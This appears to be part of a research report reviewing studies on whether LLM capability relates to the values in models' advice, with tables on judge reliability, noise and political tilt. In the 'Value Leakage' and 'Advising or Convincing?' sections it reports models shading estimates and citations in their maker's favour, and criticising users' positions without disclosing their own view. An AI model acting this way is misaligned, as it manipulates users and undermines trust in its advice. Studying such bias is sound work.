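The two judges' scores correlated at 0.575. If the judges are equally good, the reliability of their average score (the share of its variation that isn't noise) is 2r/(1 + r), or 0.73 here. This level of agreement is fairly normal. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, seven models shared 60% of the variation, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.53 between pairs. But if both judges lean towards individualism, that bias counts as agreement, and the audit used no human raters to detect it.

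The judges saw the answer and the user's country but not the dilemma, and knowing the country could have biased their scores. Nigeria allows a partial check because its plain version is in English and names no country, so it should be identical to the American one. The answers averaged 4.17 when the judges' instructions named Nigeria and 4.23 when they named the US, so any bias was probably small in this case.

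A bigger worry is that a model would look individualist if it simply went along with the user. The wife says she doesn't want to give up her career, and the person with severe anxiety says they need the therapy their family opposes. Individualism is also distinct from liberty in one dilemma, where the user has found out that a relative is harming people outside the family. Reporting the relative goes against family loyalty but protects the public, so the answer that does most for collective welfare could score high on individualism.

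Three models are too few for a useful correlation with capability. With three models and two unrelated, normally distributed measures, r is above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time, and it has to reach 0.997 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Claude and GPT-5.4 also scored almost the same, so only Gemini's lower score needs explaining. Gemini 2.5 Flash belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line and is probably the weakest of the three. Its score could come from its lower capability, from Google's training, or from the way the test worked on a weaker model, so all three views can explain it.

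### Collective responsibility in role-play

A model that favours the wife's career may still favour strong obligations in public life. In the role-play test *PoliticsBench*, seven models leaned liberal and Grok did not. Each model played a character through 20 political scenarios, each with four stages of growing pressure to take a side. In one scenario, surveillance cameras cut crime by 40% but wrongly flag the character as a suspect, and the model has to say what it would sacrifice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the answers from 0 to 20 on ten traits, two of which are relevant to the nurse's question.

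| Model | Collective responsibility | Individual responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 17.25 | 15.38 |
| GPT | 16.91 | 14.12 |
| DeepSeek | 16.10 | 12.32 |
| Qwen, base model | 15.67 | 12.79 |
| Llama | 14.58 | 13.43 |
| Claude | 14.20 | 12.47 |
| Gemini | 13.84 | 13.35 |
| Grok | 9.34 | 18.55 |

Seven of the eight models scored high on collective responsibility, all within 3.5 points of each other. They also scored fairly high on individual responsibility, which here means self-reliance and making one's own decisions. The benchmark's overall score counts collective responsibility as liberal and individual responsibility as conservative, as though more of one meant less of the other.

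The table supports that assumption only because it includes Grok. Across all eight models, the correlation between the two traits is −0.63. Without Grok it is +0.58, meaning that models that stressed shared obligations more also tended to stress self-reliance more. Seven models are too few to establish a positive relation, and a judge that gives fuller answers higher marks on both traits could produce one. Still, the result doesn't look like a single scale with liberty at one end and the group at the other.

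### Which arguments models emphasise

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, looked for political leanings in what models emphasise. They asked eight models neutral questions about 28 contested topics, such as whether to ban homeschooling, and limited the answers to various lengths, from 50 words upwards. A professional debater had written 243 key arguments for and against these proposals. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check which of these arguments appeared in each of 6,645 answers, and it agreed with two human annotators slightly more than the annotators agreed with each other.

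For each topic that raised a social issue, the researchers labeled one side libertarian and the other authoritarian. For economic issues, they labeled the sides left and right. A model's tilt is positive if it gives more weight to libertarian or left-wing arguments. The list of arguments itself tilts slightly, by 0.040 on the social axis and 0.063 on the economic axis, so these values are the baselines.

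The researchers measured the weight models gave to arguments by how many they included, which ones they kept when they had to be brief, and how many words they gave them. Every model leaned libertarian and left-wing on all three measures, except that Grok 4 was slightly below the economic baseline on the first. Among the arguments kept in short answers, the tilt averaged 0.30 on the social axis and 0.18 on the economic axis. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for five models in English, Spanish and French. All 15 placements were economically left-wing, and all except GPT-3.5 in French were socially libertarian.

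The labels apply to whole sides of a debate, so a libertarian tilt isn't quite the same as a preference for liberty. On assisted suicide, the claim that people should be free to end their lives counts as libertarian, and so does the welfare argument that assisted suicide reduces suffering. A model could therefore get a high social tilt by emphasising welfare arguments for the libertarian side.

### Whether liberty against welfare is one scale

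Across the eight models, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found a rank correlation of −0.02 between the social and economic tilts in the arguments that models kept when brief. Knowing which model was most libertarian did not help predict which was most left-wing. The same calculation using word counts gives 0.33. With only eight models, neither figure rules out a moderate relation, but neither supports combining the two axes into one score.

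Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also in the advice audit. Claude's advice on personal dilemmas was 0.43 points more individualist than Gemini's. The order was reversed on political topics, where Claude had the lowest social tilt of the eight models (0.24) and Gemini had the highest (0.36). Claude's social tilt was also lower when measured by number of words. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, and the studies used different questions, but averaging the two results would hide a difference in each.

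A small test in Chinese supports the same conclusion. *The Missing Sentence*, a blog post by pakesmichael, tested models with a question from a 28-year-old woman in Shenzhen, who asks whether to move home because her ageing parents want her to. None of the five answers from Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, included a statement that the decision was hers, but 18 of the 20 answers from GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and two settings of Gemini 3.5 Flash did. Yet Kimi K3's social tilt in the argument study was 0.31, about average. The blogger describes Kimi K3 as the most capable model in the test, which is evidence against the idea that capability leads models to favour personal choice, though it comes from only one model and one question. All 25 answers gave much the same practical advice, such as agreeing a trial period of two or three years and visiting more often.

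Other studies find a stronger link between views. The clearest is *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), which had seven models answer political questions in assigned roles. Every model came closer to its targets, by 5.8 to 12.9 percentage points, when a role combined left-wing economics with social progress, or right-wing economics with tradition, than when it reversed these pairings. This is evidence that models have learned which opinions usually go together in people, but it is weaker evidence about how default answers vary from one model to another.

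The collective side of the scale may also need dividing. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) applied principal component analysis to models' values and kept five factors, one of which included public benefit, community and social cohesion. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), four models allocated welfare budgets and differed mainly in whether they concentrated the money on a few programmes or spread it out.

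Models are also more willing to limit some freedoms than others. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports that models accept limits on economic and social rights more readily than on civil and political ones, which complicates any claim that they favour the collective in politics. But freedom of movement, the right the nurse would use to work abroad, was among the rights they were most willing to limit.

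To take an invented example, a model could advise without contradiction that a woman should choose her own career and that taxes should pay for her parents' care, since public care makes it easier for her to leave. A study that combined questions about personal choice and taxation into one liberty score could miss a strong relation with capability.

| Capability score | Sides with personal choice in family dilemmas | Sides with personal choice over public provision | Combined liberty score |
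|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 120 | 65% | 45% | 55% |
| 140 | 75% | 35% | 55% |

Capability correlates perfectly with answers on family dilemmas (+1) and on public provision (−1). The combined score doesn't vary, so anyone who used it would conclude that capability was unrelated to values.

### How little the models differ

Even on family dilemmas alone, the models may be too similar for a score to predict much. In the advice audit, the largest difference between two models' average scores was 0.46 points. Adding the user's country to a prompt in the local language lowered the average from 3.94 to 3.74, a drop of 0.20. A rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics suggests that the choice of model accounts for about 2% of the variation in the gaps. Some of that variation comes from the faulty anchors, but the share would still be only about 8% if compared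 with the spread of DeepSeek-V3's own scores.

The language of the prompt also mattered. For the same country, Claude was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini was 0.14 points more individualist. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) tested eight models on 600 questions about personal relationships. The models gave different advice when they answered in another language than when they answered in English as a supposed native speaker of that language. They more often chose to confront the other person when answering in English. Varying the prompt language or persona from model to model could therefore easily create differences as large as the differences being studied.

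*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports even closer agreement. Ten leading models faced 3,000 real-life dilemmas, and the profiles of how often their choices expressed each of ten values correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair of models. Such a correlation mostly reflects which values are common and which are rare, so it can hide differences that benchmark scores might predict. Suppose one model's choices express freedom 30% of the time and family duty 25%, while another's express them 27% and 28% of the time. If the other eight values range from 15% down to 1% and are the same for both models, the profiles still correlate at 0.99, although the models rank freedom and duty in opposite orders.

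Models don't always agree this closely. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared the values behind clinical decisions and found no significant difference between how much leading models varied and how much physicians did. Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement between models in stress tests designed to set values against each other. The nurse's dilemma also sets values against each other, so models may differ more on it than in ordinary conversations.

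Noise makes up more of the variation when the real differences are small, which lowers the correlation that a study can observe. If the noise is unrelated to anything else, then on average

observed r ≈ true r × √(reliability of the capability score × reliability of the values measure)

Suppose models side with personal freedom in about 70% of dilemmas and each answer is an independent draw. The noise in a model's percentage then has a standard deviation of 14.5 points with 10 dilemmas, 3.2 with 200 and 1.0 with 2,000. The table gives the correlation a researcher would expect if capability completely determined the models' true leanings and were measured without error.

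| Real standard deviation between models | 10 dilemmas | 200 dilemmas | 2,000 dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 3 points | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 1 point | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.70 |

For example, if models really differ by 3 points and the true correlation is 0.6, a study with 200 dilemmas would measure a correlation of about 0.41 (0.6 × 0.68). With ten dilemmas, as in the audit, it would measure about 0.12.

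The published studies fall somewhere in the middle of this range. The spread between repeated runs implies a reliability of about 0.64 for the social tilt in models' brief answers, so the tilt's correlation with capability is unlikely to exceed 0.80. This estimate accounts only for noise between runs, and changing the topics would add more noise. For the overall score in *PoliticsBench*, a similar estimate based on the variation between scenarios gives a reliability of 0.91 with Grok and 0.58 without it. Most of the measurable difference among the eight models is between Grok and the rest, so a correlation with capability would depend largely on how capable Grok is.

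## Whether values stated in tests carry over into advice

Most of the evidence linking capability to values comes from questionnaires and forced-choice questions, but people rarely ask for advice in that form. A model that picks "go" in a test could still write the nurse a page of considerations that leads her to stay. Test results only help here if a model's choices predict its own advice, and if models that differ on the test also differ in their advice. There is good evidence that choices predict advice in simple cases, but much less evidence that differences between models carry over, and a correlation with benchmark scores depends on those differences.

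*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports the strongest link between models' preferences in tests and their advice. Five models chose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, the same models advised a user which of the two to donate to. The rankings from the models' choices and from their advice were nearly the same, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. When the models instead divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were still 0.80 to 0.91.

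The preferences had little effect on how well the models performed. In one test, correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, but by less than one percentage point. One model showed signs of the opposite, and two showed no clear difference. There was also no effect on longer tasks that required tools, though the samples were small.

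The donation questions were an easy case because the request for advice closely resembled the test. Both offered a choice between two named recipients, and the user mentioned no circumstances or values. The correlations also compare recipients within each model. If all five models ranked a cancer charity above a golf club and advised accordingly, each would show a strong correlation even though they all gave the same advice. Slama and colleagues don't name the models, so readers can't look up their benchmark scores.

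An informal test on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, comes closer to comparing models. Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, used the value conflicts from Zhang and colleagues' stress tests. They gave every value a strength θ for each model, so that the chance of value A winning over value B, apart from an adjustment for slanted wording, is

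P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The difference in θ between "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" in fiction was 1.73 for GPT-4.1-mini, which gives a probability of 85%, and 7.10 for Grok-4, which gives 99.9%.

These rankings predicted the winner in requests not used to fit them 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. o3 and o4-mini are both OpenAI reasoning models that do well on benchmarks, so a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model's values are easy to predict.

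Hua and colleagues then had an AI auditor hold longer conversations with four models whose rankings had predicted well. Within each model, the rankings did better than chance at predicting which value would dominate. They predicted differences between some pairs of models but not others. The test used only 20 pairs of values, chosen because the models' rankings disagreed on them, so smaller differences would probably carry over less well.

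Asking models to describe their own values may not help. *Strangers to Themselves*, a 2026 paper, used questions such as how many times out of 100 a model would put one value above another. Its full title gives the conclusion that models' self-descriptions are generic.

### From a short choice to a longer answer

A forced choice records a decision but not the reason for it. For each of eight dilemmas, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) paired each possible decision with each of the two conflicting values, giving four replies. In the case of a nurse deciding whether to go or stay, one reply could tell her to go because her life is her own, and another because the higher salary would pay for better care for her father. A test that offered only "go" and "stay" would count both replies as siding with personal freedom.

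Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values behind models' choices with the values in their longer answers. They used everyday dilemmas in which each possible action was already labelled with the values that supported it. In the short version, a model picked an action, and an algorithm estimated from all its picks how strongly it favoured each of 301 values. In the long version, the model wrote a fixed number of arguments, starting with those that reflected its most preferred values. Values that appeared earlier counted as stronger.

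Across five small open models, the values stated in tests were only weakly related to the values in advice. For example, Llama 3 8B consistently chose not to report illegal content that a technician had found on a client's computer, which protects the client's privacy. But in its longer answers, it often gave several arguments for reporting the client before mentioning privacy.

Nair and Wang write in a footnote that larger models had lower correlations, but their table shows higher ones in both families they checked. The table below gives the results with ten arguments for the versions trained as assistants. Part of the mismatch between values in tests and in long answers is noise, because a model's values also changed when it wrote its long answers again. The last column roughly corrects for this by dividing the first correlation by the square root of the second.

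| Model | Short choices against long answers | Long answers against repeated long answers | Short against long, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The correction assumes that the short choices contain no noise, so the real relation may be stronger. Even so, the choices seem to predict the longer answers of large models better than those of small ones. A trend from small to large models on a forced-choice test might therefore look quite different in their advice. The evidence comes from two model families from 2024, and it consists of lists of arguments rather than advice. A good adviser might start with whatever worries the nurse most, regardless of the adviser's own priorities.

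The task around a question can also change the answer. Debevc and colleagues showed that wording and format affect results on the Political Compass Test. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the writing task instead. Five models made over 1.2 million choices, either with no stated task or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They could reason briefly before choosing.

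In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as how interesting their cultures are. Their choices differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between two tasks. The figure was also 37% for Llama 3.3 70B, but rewording the question produced significant differences in only 10% of that model's comparisons, and changing the randomness setting did so in 5%.

The other experiment used 50 outcomes in the style of *Utility Engineering*. The overall order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The rate at which a model traded one outcome for another varied more between tasks, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The study shows that the setting matters, but none of its tasks involved advising a person, so it doesn't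 show which values a model's advice would reflect.

Trhlik and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity increases with capability. In the country comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, had 15 significant differences out of 60, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest, had 33. But a smaller change is enough to produce a significant result in a model that answers more consistently. Across the 50 outcomes, ranks changed by an average of 2.7 places for Llama and 2.6 for Claude. The trading rates support the suggestion, since the highest was typically 1.69 times the lowest for Llama and 3.68 times for Claude. The relation is uncertain because the measures conflict and only five models were tested.

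### When the user already leans one way

The nurse may already lean toward one answer when she asks. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's answer depends on the user's lean and how much on the side the model picks by itself. The study used 220 questions without a correct answer, on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI.

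The researchers first made each of six models choose a side, six times per question and with the order of the sides balanced. Then, in fresh conversations, they made three kinds of request:

- Advocacy: write the strongest argument for a given side.
- Hypothetical: help a user who leans towards one side think through a question that someone has asked them.
- Advice: help a user who leans towards one side make a decision of their own.

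They made every request once for each side and sampled three answers each time. Two other models scored how far each answer supported either side, from −4 to +4. Pradhan and colleagues then set the signs so that a positive score always supports the side the model had picked. If s₁ is the score when the user leans towards that side and s₂ is the score when the user leans away from it, then

influence of the model's pick = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

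influence of the user's lean = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

Suppose a model picks "go" in the forced choice, and its answer scores +3 if the nurse leans towards going and −1 if she leans towards staying. The model's pick then has an influence of 1 and her lean an influence of 2. The model mostly follows her, but both answers are one point closer to "go" than if it only followed her.

In the advocacy requests, all six models argued for whichever side they were given. The requested side's influence averaged 3.87 out of 4, and the influence of the model's own pick was close to zero. The models differed sharply when a user wanted help thinking through an issue. The table shows the results for hypothetical requests about public policy, with two columns calculated from the published averages.

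| Model | Influence of the model's pick | Influence of the user's lean | Score if the user agrees with the pick | Score if the user disagrees | Answers with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 2.93 | 0.11 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 3.34 | −2.74 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 3.09 | −2.59 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.94 | −2.56 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.98 | −0.36 | 89% |
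| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.60 | 88% |

Pradhan and colleagues conclude that Grok overrides the user, that Ministral, Qwen and GPT adopt the user's position, and that Claude and Muse abstain. "Overrides" is a little strong for Grok. It nearly always reached a verdict, but its average score for users who disagreed was close to zero, so it must have followed some of them and contradicted others. On cancelling student debt, it answered "No" whichever way the user leaned.

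Judging these models by a forced-choice test alone would have been misleading. When it had to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions, compared with 4% for Claude. Its picks averaged 3.03 in strength, much closer to Grok's 3.37 than to Claude's 1.96. But when users wanted help, Muse behaved almost exactly like Claude and very differently from Grok.

The three-way split comes from the hypothetical requests. When the decision was the user's own, the influence of the user's leaning fell by about half a point on average, while the influence of the model's pick stayed about the same. For every model, its own pick influenced its advice more than four times as strongly on moral dilemmas as on public policy. The nurse's question is closer to the moral dilemmas, so a model's forced choice may predict its advice to her better than the policy results suggest.

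Users would often struggle to notice this influence. In the hypothetical requests, when the user's side conflicted with the model's pick, 46% of answers criticised only the user's side, compared with 16% when the two matched. Of the answers that criticised only the user's side, 85% didn't mention that the model had a view. For the three models with public weights, the researchers could also tell from the models' internal activity whether the user's lean matched the model's pick. For Ministral on policy questions, they were right 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%, even though its answers mostly followed the user. Changing that activity reversed the answers of two of the three models, which suggests that this activity can affect what users read.

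Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training, because every model could argue either side when asked. Capability could still affect how much a model tends to follow users, but the groups don't follow any obvious order of capability, since GPT-5.6 Terra behaved like the much smaller Ministral 14B. The study used only one wording for each kind of request, and every user said which way they leaned, so it doesn't show what the models advise when the nurse only asks what to do.

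### A preference or concern for the user

Values can also affect advice through the facts a model includes. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' values change answers that should be neutral. In one task, a user asked for an estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and added that money would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold or, in another version, below it. Most models' estimates shifted towards whichever result helped the cause.

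In another task, Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, their maker, than in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias. In a grading task, coding agents based on Claude and GPT preferred answers labeled with the name of a stronger model, although the same model had written them all.

In the task most like the nurse's, the user asked for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one leading a team. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make their work more meaningful in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The paper tends to support accepting the better-paid but duller job. A model that favoured family duty could influence the nurse in a similar way, by citing more research on loneliness abroad. Someone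 who labelled the values in a single answer might miss this influence, because it only shows up when many answers are compared.

The clearest comparison of stated preferences with behaviour used 100 leisure activities in Los Angeles, such as hiking and hunting. The models scored each activity by preference from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a group of friends asked them to pick one of two activities at random. GPT-5.5's preference scores correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could use a clock reading as a source of chance, partly because it often chose how to interpret the reading after seeing it. The correlation was 0.13 when the model had a coin-flip tool.

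The models may instead have picked what they judged best for the friends. To test this, Betley and colleagues also collected scores for how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation. The table gives the results without tools. Its last two columns show partial correlations, which measure how closely one score follows the picks after accounting for the other score.

| Model | Preference | User's welfare | Preference, allowing for welfare | Welfare, allowing for preference |
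|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Preference explains the picks better for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini, welfare explains them better for Claude Opus 4.8, and both seem to matter for GPT-5.5. This distinction matters for the view that capability changes values. If a stronger model tells the nurse to go more often, it may be better at judging what would be good for her while still weighing freedom against family the same way.

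More reasoning weakened the link between preferences and picks for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and neither Claude Opus model showed a bias at the highest reasoning setting. Reasoning also tends to raise benchmark scores, so a model could score higher while giving advice that reflects its preferences less, even if those preferences stay the same. Betley and colleagues designed most of the tasks while testing Claude models, so they warn against using the results to rank developers.

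### Whether capability changes the adapting

A model can follow a preference the nurse states more easily than it can work out what she values. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do the harder task. The researchers showed nine models a series of choices by one user that always paired a value with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always choose an option that respected tradition and used formal language over one that promoted security and used informal language. The researchers then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose tradition in informal language or security in formal language.

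The models predicted the choice that matched the value in only 30% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. They mostly followed the superficial feature, and seeing 40 examples helped no more than seeing 5. Reasoning before answering lowered the rate to 25%, and telling the models to follow the value raised it only to 33%.

Larger models did slightly worse overall, but the smaller model did better in only three of the five pairs. Llama 3 8B scored 37% and the 70B version 24%, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 40% and the smaller Flash-Lite 34%.

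The value and the feature explained the user's earlier choices equally well, so the low rate isn't simply a failure. The researchers told the people who checked the material which value the user preferred, so the study doesn't show how well people would infer it. The study also left out individual-focused values, such as self-direction, and tested predictions rather than advice. Still, it suggests that a model could adapt to the nurse's tone and misjudge how much she cares about her family.

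Adaptation can create a correlation between capability and advice even if every model has the same leaning. Suppose positive scores now mean advice that favours personal freedom. Let a be the model's own leaning, d the influence of the user's lean, and u be +1 for a user who leans towards freedom and −1 for one who leans towards family duty. The score of the advice is then

a + d × u

In this invented example, all three models have the same leaning, but the more capable ones follow the user more.

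| Capability score | a | d | Advice to a user who leans towards freedom | Advice to a user who leans towards family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 120 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 140 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 |

A researcher who tested only users leaning towards freedom would find a correlation of +1 between capability and individualist advice, while testing only users leaning towards family would give −1. With equal numbers of both, the advice would average 1 for every model and the relation would disappear. This is a practical problem for the audit of advice in ten countries, because some of its users stated a lean.

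*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) examined the opening messages of 10,000 English conversations and classified 92 as requests for advice, 23 of which involved a conflict between important values. The researchers note that people asking for advice often state their competing priorities. Those priorities may change during a conversation, since *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with language models temporarily shifts people's values towards a more personal focus.

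It is still uncertain whether more capable models adapt more. In Ren and colleagues' 2024 results, stronger chat models repeated the user's preferred answer more often, which fits the invented example. The six models in *Advising or Convincing?* show no clear pattern, and the evidence from *LLMs Contain Multitudes* is mixed and concerns the task more than the user. If adaptation does rise with capability, the nurse could infer from a higher benchmark score that the advice is more likely to follow her own preference, but not which option the model would favor without knowing that preference.

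## What two published comparisons of models show

Two published studies come closer than most to relating a general rating of language models to the models' values. One examines how models divide work in a group, and the other examines what they prioritise when an AI system faces a dilemma. Neither tests advice to a person like the nurse, so both are indirect evidence.

### A mayor with 12 workers

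In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 20 leading models play the mayor of a small town who assigns mathematics problems and research questions to 12 workers, which are smaller language models. A worker earns a commission for every task it gets, even if its answer is wrong, so the mayor distributes income as well as work.

At the start, the mayor sees each worker's benchmark scores. After every assignment, it also sees the workers' results so far, the group's efficiency and how unequally it has shared the work. Efficiency is the total reward for correct answers divided by the total cost, which is higher for workers that write long answers or run slowly. The measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which economists often use for incomes. If n workers receive x₁, x₂, … xₙ tasks, then

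Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n² × average of x)

Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, and the combined score is fairness multiplied by efficiency. Suppose a mayor has 12 tasks and three workers, and each attempt costs 1. Worker A solves every task, B solves half and C solves none.

| Tasks for A, B and C | Solved | Efficiency | Gini | Fairness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
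| 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The combined score is slightly higher for the compromise. In the real test, the 20 models' fairness averaged 0.50, the same as if six of twelve workers split the work equally and the other six got none.

### How the scores relate to Arena ratings

In their October 2025 preprint, Shi and colleagues call general ability, as measured by Arena ratings from users' votes, a poor predictor of skill at this task. The July 2026 conference version also covers 20 models and makes the same main claims, but its abstract says that general ability "misaligns" with allocation skill. The correlations below were calculated for this report from the preprint's results and are not Shi and colleagues' figures. As a check, the last column uses the models' ranks in LMArena's October 2025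 *Leaderboard Overview*, leaving out one Qwen model that could match several entries.

| Result | Correlation with Arena rating (20 models) | 95% interval | Rank correlation (19 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | −0.67 | −0.86 to −0.32 | −0.56 |
| Efficiency | −0.60 | −0.82 to −0.21 | −0.56 |
| Fairness | −0.10 | −0.52 to 0.36 | −0.09 |

The rating predicts the combined score fairly well, since a correlation of −0.67 means that it accounts for about 45% of the variation, so "poor predictor" is misleading. However, models with higher ratings tend to have lower scores, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. The relation comes mainly from efficiency. Fairness, the part of the score closest to a value, has almost no relation to the rating, although the interval is wide enough to allow a moderate one in either direction.

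The preprint's data appear to contain some errors. The preprint gives GPT-4o a rating of 1430, but LMArena lists 1440, and using 1440 changes the first correlation to −0.64. One table gives DeepSeek-V3.1's fairness as 0.531 and another as 0.469. The two values add up to 1, so the first is probably the model's Gini coefficient. Correcting this barely changes the rank correlation for fairness.

The combined scores also differ from the product of the published averages. For Claude Sonnet 4, 0.490 × 68.93 is 33.8, but its published combined score is 27.98. This could happen if the researchers multiplied the two measures within each run and then averaged the results. If they had multiplied the averages, Claude Sonnet 4 would have come first instead of fifth.

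### Skill, preference and a narrow range

Efficiency could be low because the mayor deliberately gives work to weaker workers, which would be a preference, or because it misjudges which workers are good, which would be a lack of skill. Shi and colleagues find evidence of misjudgement. Models with high Arena ratings tended to keep assigning tasks according to the workers' initial benchmark scores, even when the workers' results didn't justify it. Across the 20 models, the published figures imply a correlation of −0.80 between this reliance on the initial scores and the combined score. That is stronger than the correlation with Arena rating, and the reliance reflects how well a model learns from evidence rather than what it values.

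Fairness also depends partly on how well a model follows instructions, not only on its preferences, because the prompt tells the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently". In a later experiment on ten of the models, promising rewards for equality raised fairness by 0.08 on average, and so did threatening penalties for inequality. The standard deviation between the 20 models was about 0.06, so changing the prompt shifted fairness by more than a model typically differed from the average.

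The ratings also cover a narrow range. All the models ranked in roughly the top 50 on LMArena's leaderboard, and six were within 17 points of each other.

| Model | Arena rating | Fairness | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1451 | 0.444 | 46.79 | 18.66 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 1440 | 0.491 | 58.67 | 26.83 |
| o3 | 1439 | 0.433 | 52.07 | 21.69 |
| GPT-5 High | 1437 | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
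| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1437 | 0.525 | 48.20 | 24.20 |
| Qwen3 Max Preview | 1434 | 0.572 | 49.18 | 24.61 |

On the usual Elo scale, users would prefer Gemini's answer to Qwen's only about 52% of the time. But these six models' combined scores cover nearly three quarters of the range for all 20 models, which means that much of the variation has little to do with their Elo ratings. The study also cannot show how a much weaker model would divide the work.

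The 20 models come from only nine developers, and six of the models are OpenAI's. The intervals above are probably too narrow because they treat the models as independent. All eight OpenAI and Google models scored below 0.50 for fairness, compared with at most five of the other 12. This fits the view that developers' choices set the values. However, the pattern needs testing on new models because it comes from looking through the finished results.

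Even if fairness and capability were clearly related, that would not answer the nurse's question, because nobody in the town has to give up their own plan for the good of the group.

### Whether the models are utilitarian

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong "utilitarian" tendency to put the group's productivity ahead of equality, but the scores cast doubt on this. If the models had this tendency, their low fairness should at least come with high efficiency. The most efficient model, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS, scored 69 on efficiency, whereas a simple rule that pursued only efficiency scored 122. Another simple rule, which used only the half of the workers with the best returns, was fairer than 14 of the 20 models.

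Fairness and efficiency correlate at −0.45 across all 20 models, which suggests some trade-off between the two. The correlation weakens to −0.30 without Grok 4, which was the second fairest model and the least efficient. But GPT-5 High was the least fair and the second least efficient. Ranking low on both looks more like poor allocation than a utilitarian preference for productivity over equality.

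A further experiment limited how much the models could write before each decision. Shi and colleagues report that the models became more utilitarian when they "think less". With the tightest limit, eight of nine models became less fair, but only five became more efficient. Hunyuan-TurboS's fairness fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and its efficiency from 69 to 47. The result still suggests that more reasoning leads to more equal allocation, at least in this task.

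The word "utilitarian" also poorly describes what the test measures. Utilitarians want to maximise total welfare, but efficiency here means correct answers per unit of cost, which ignores how the commissions affect the workers. If an extra commission helps a poor worker more than a rich one, as many utilitarians would accept, a utilitarian has a reason to share the work.

Models also seem to apply demanding standards when they judge a division rather than make one. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compared how models and people judge ways of dividing a set of items. Most models, especially those with advanced reasoning, were more likely than people to call a division fair if nobody would prefer someone else's share, and less likely to accept one that met only weaker standards. From these judgements alone, the models would not seem indifferent to equality.

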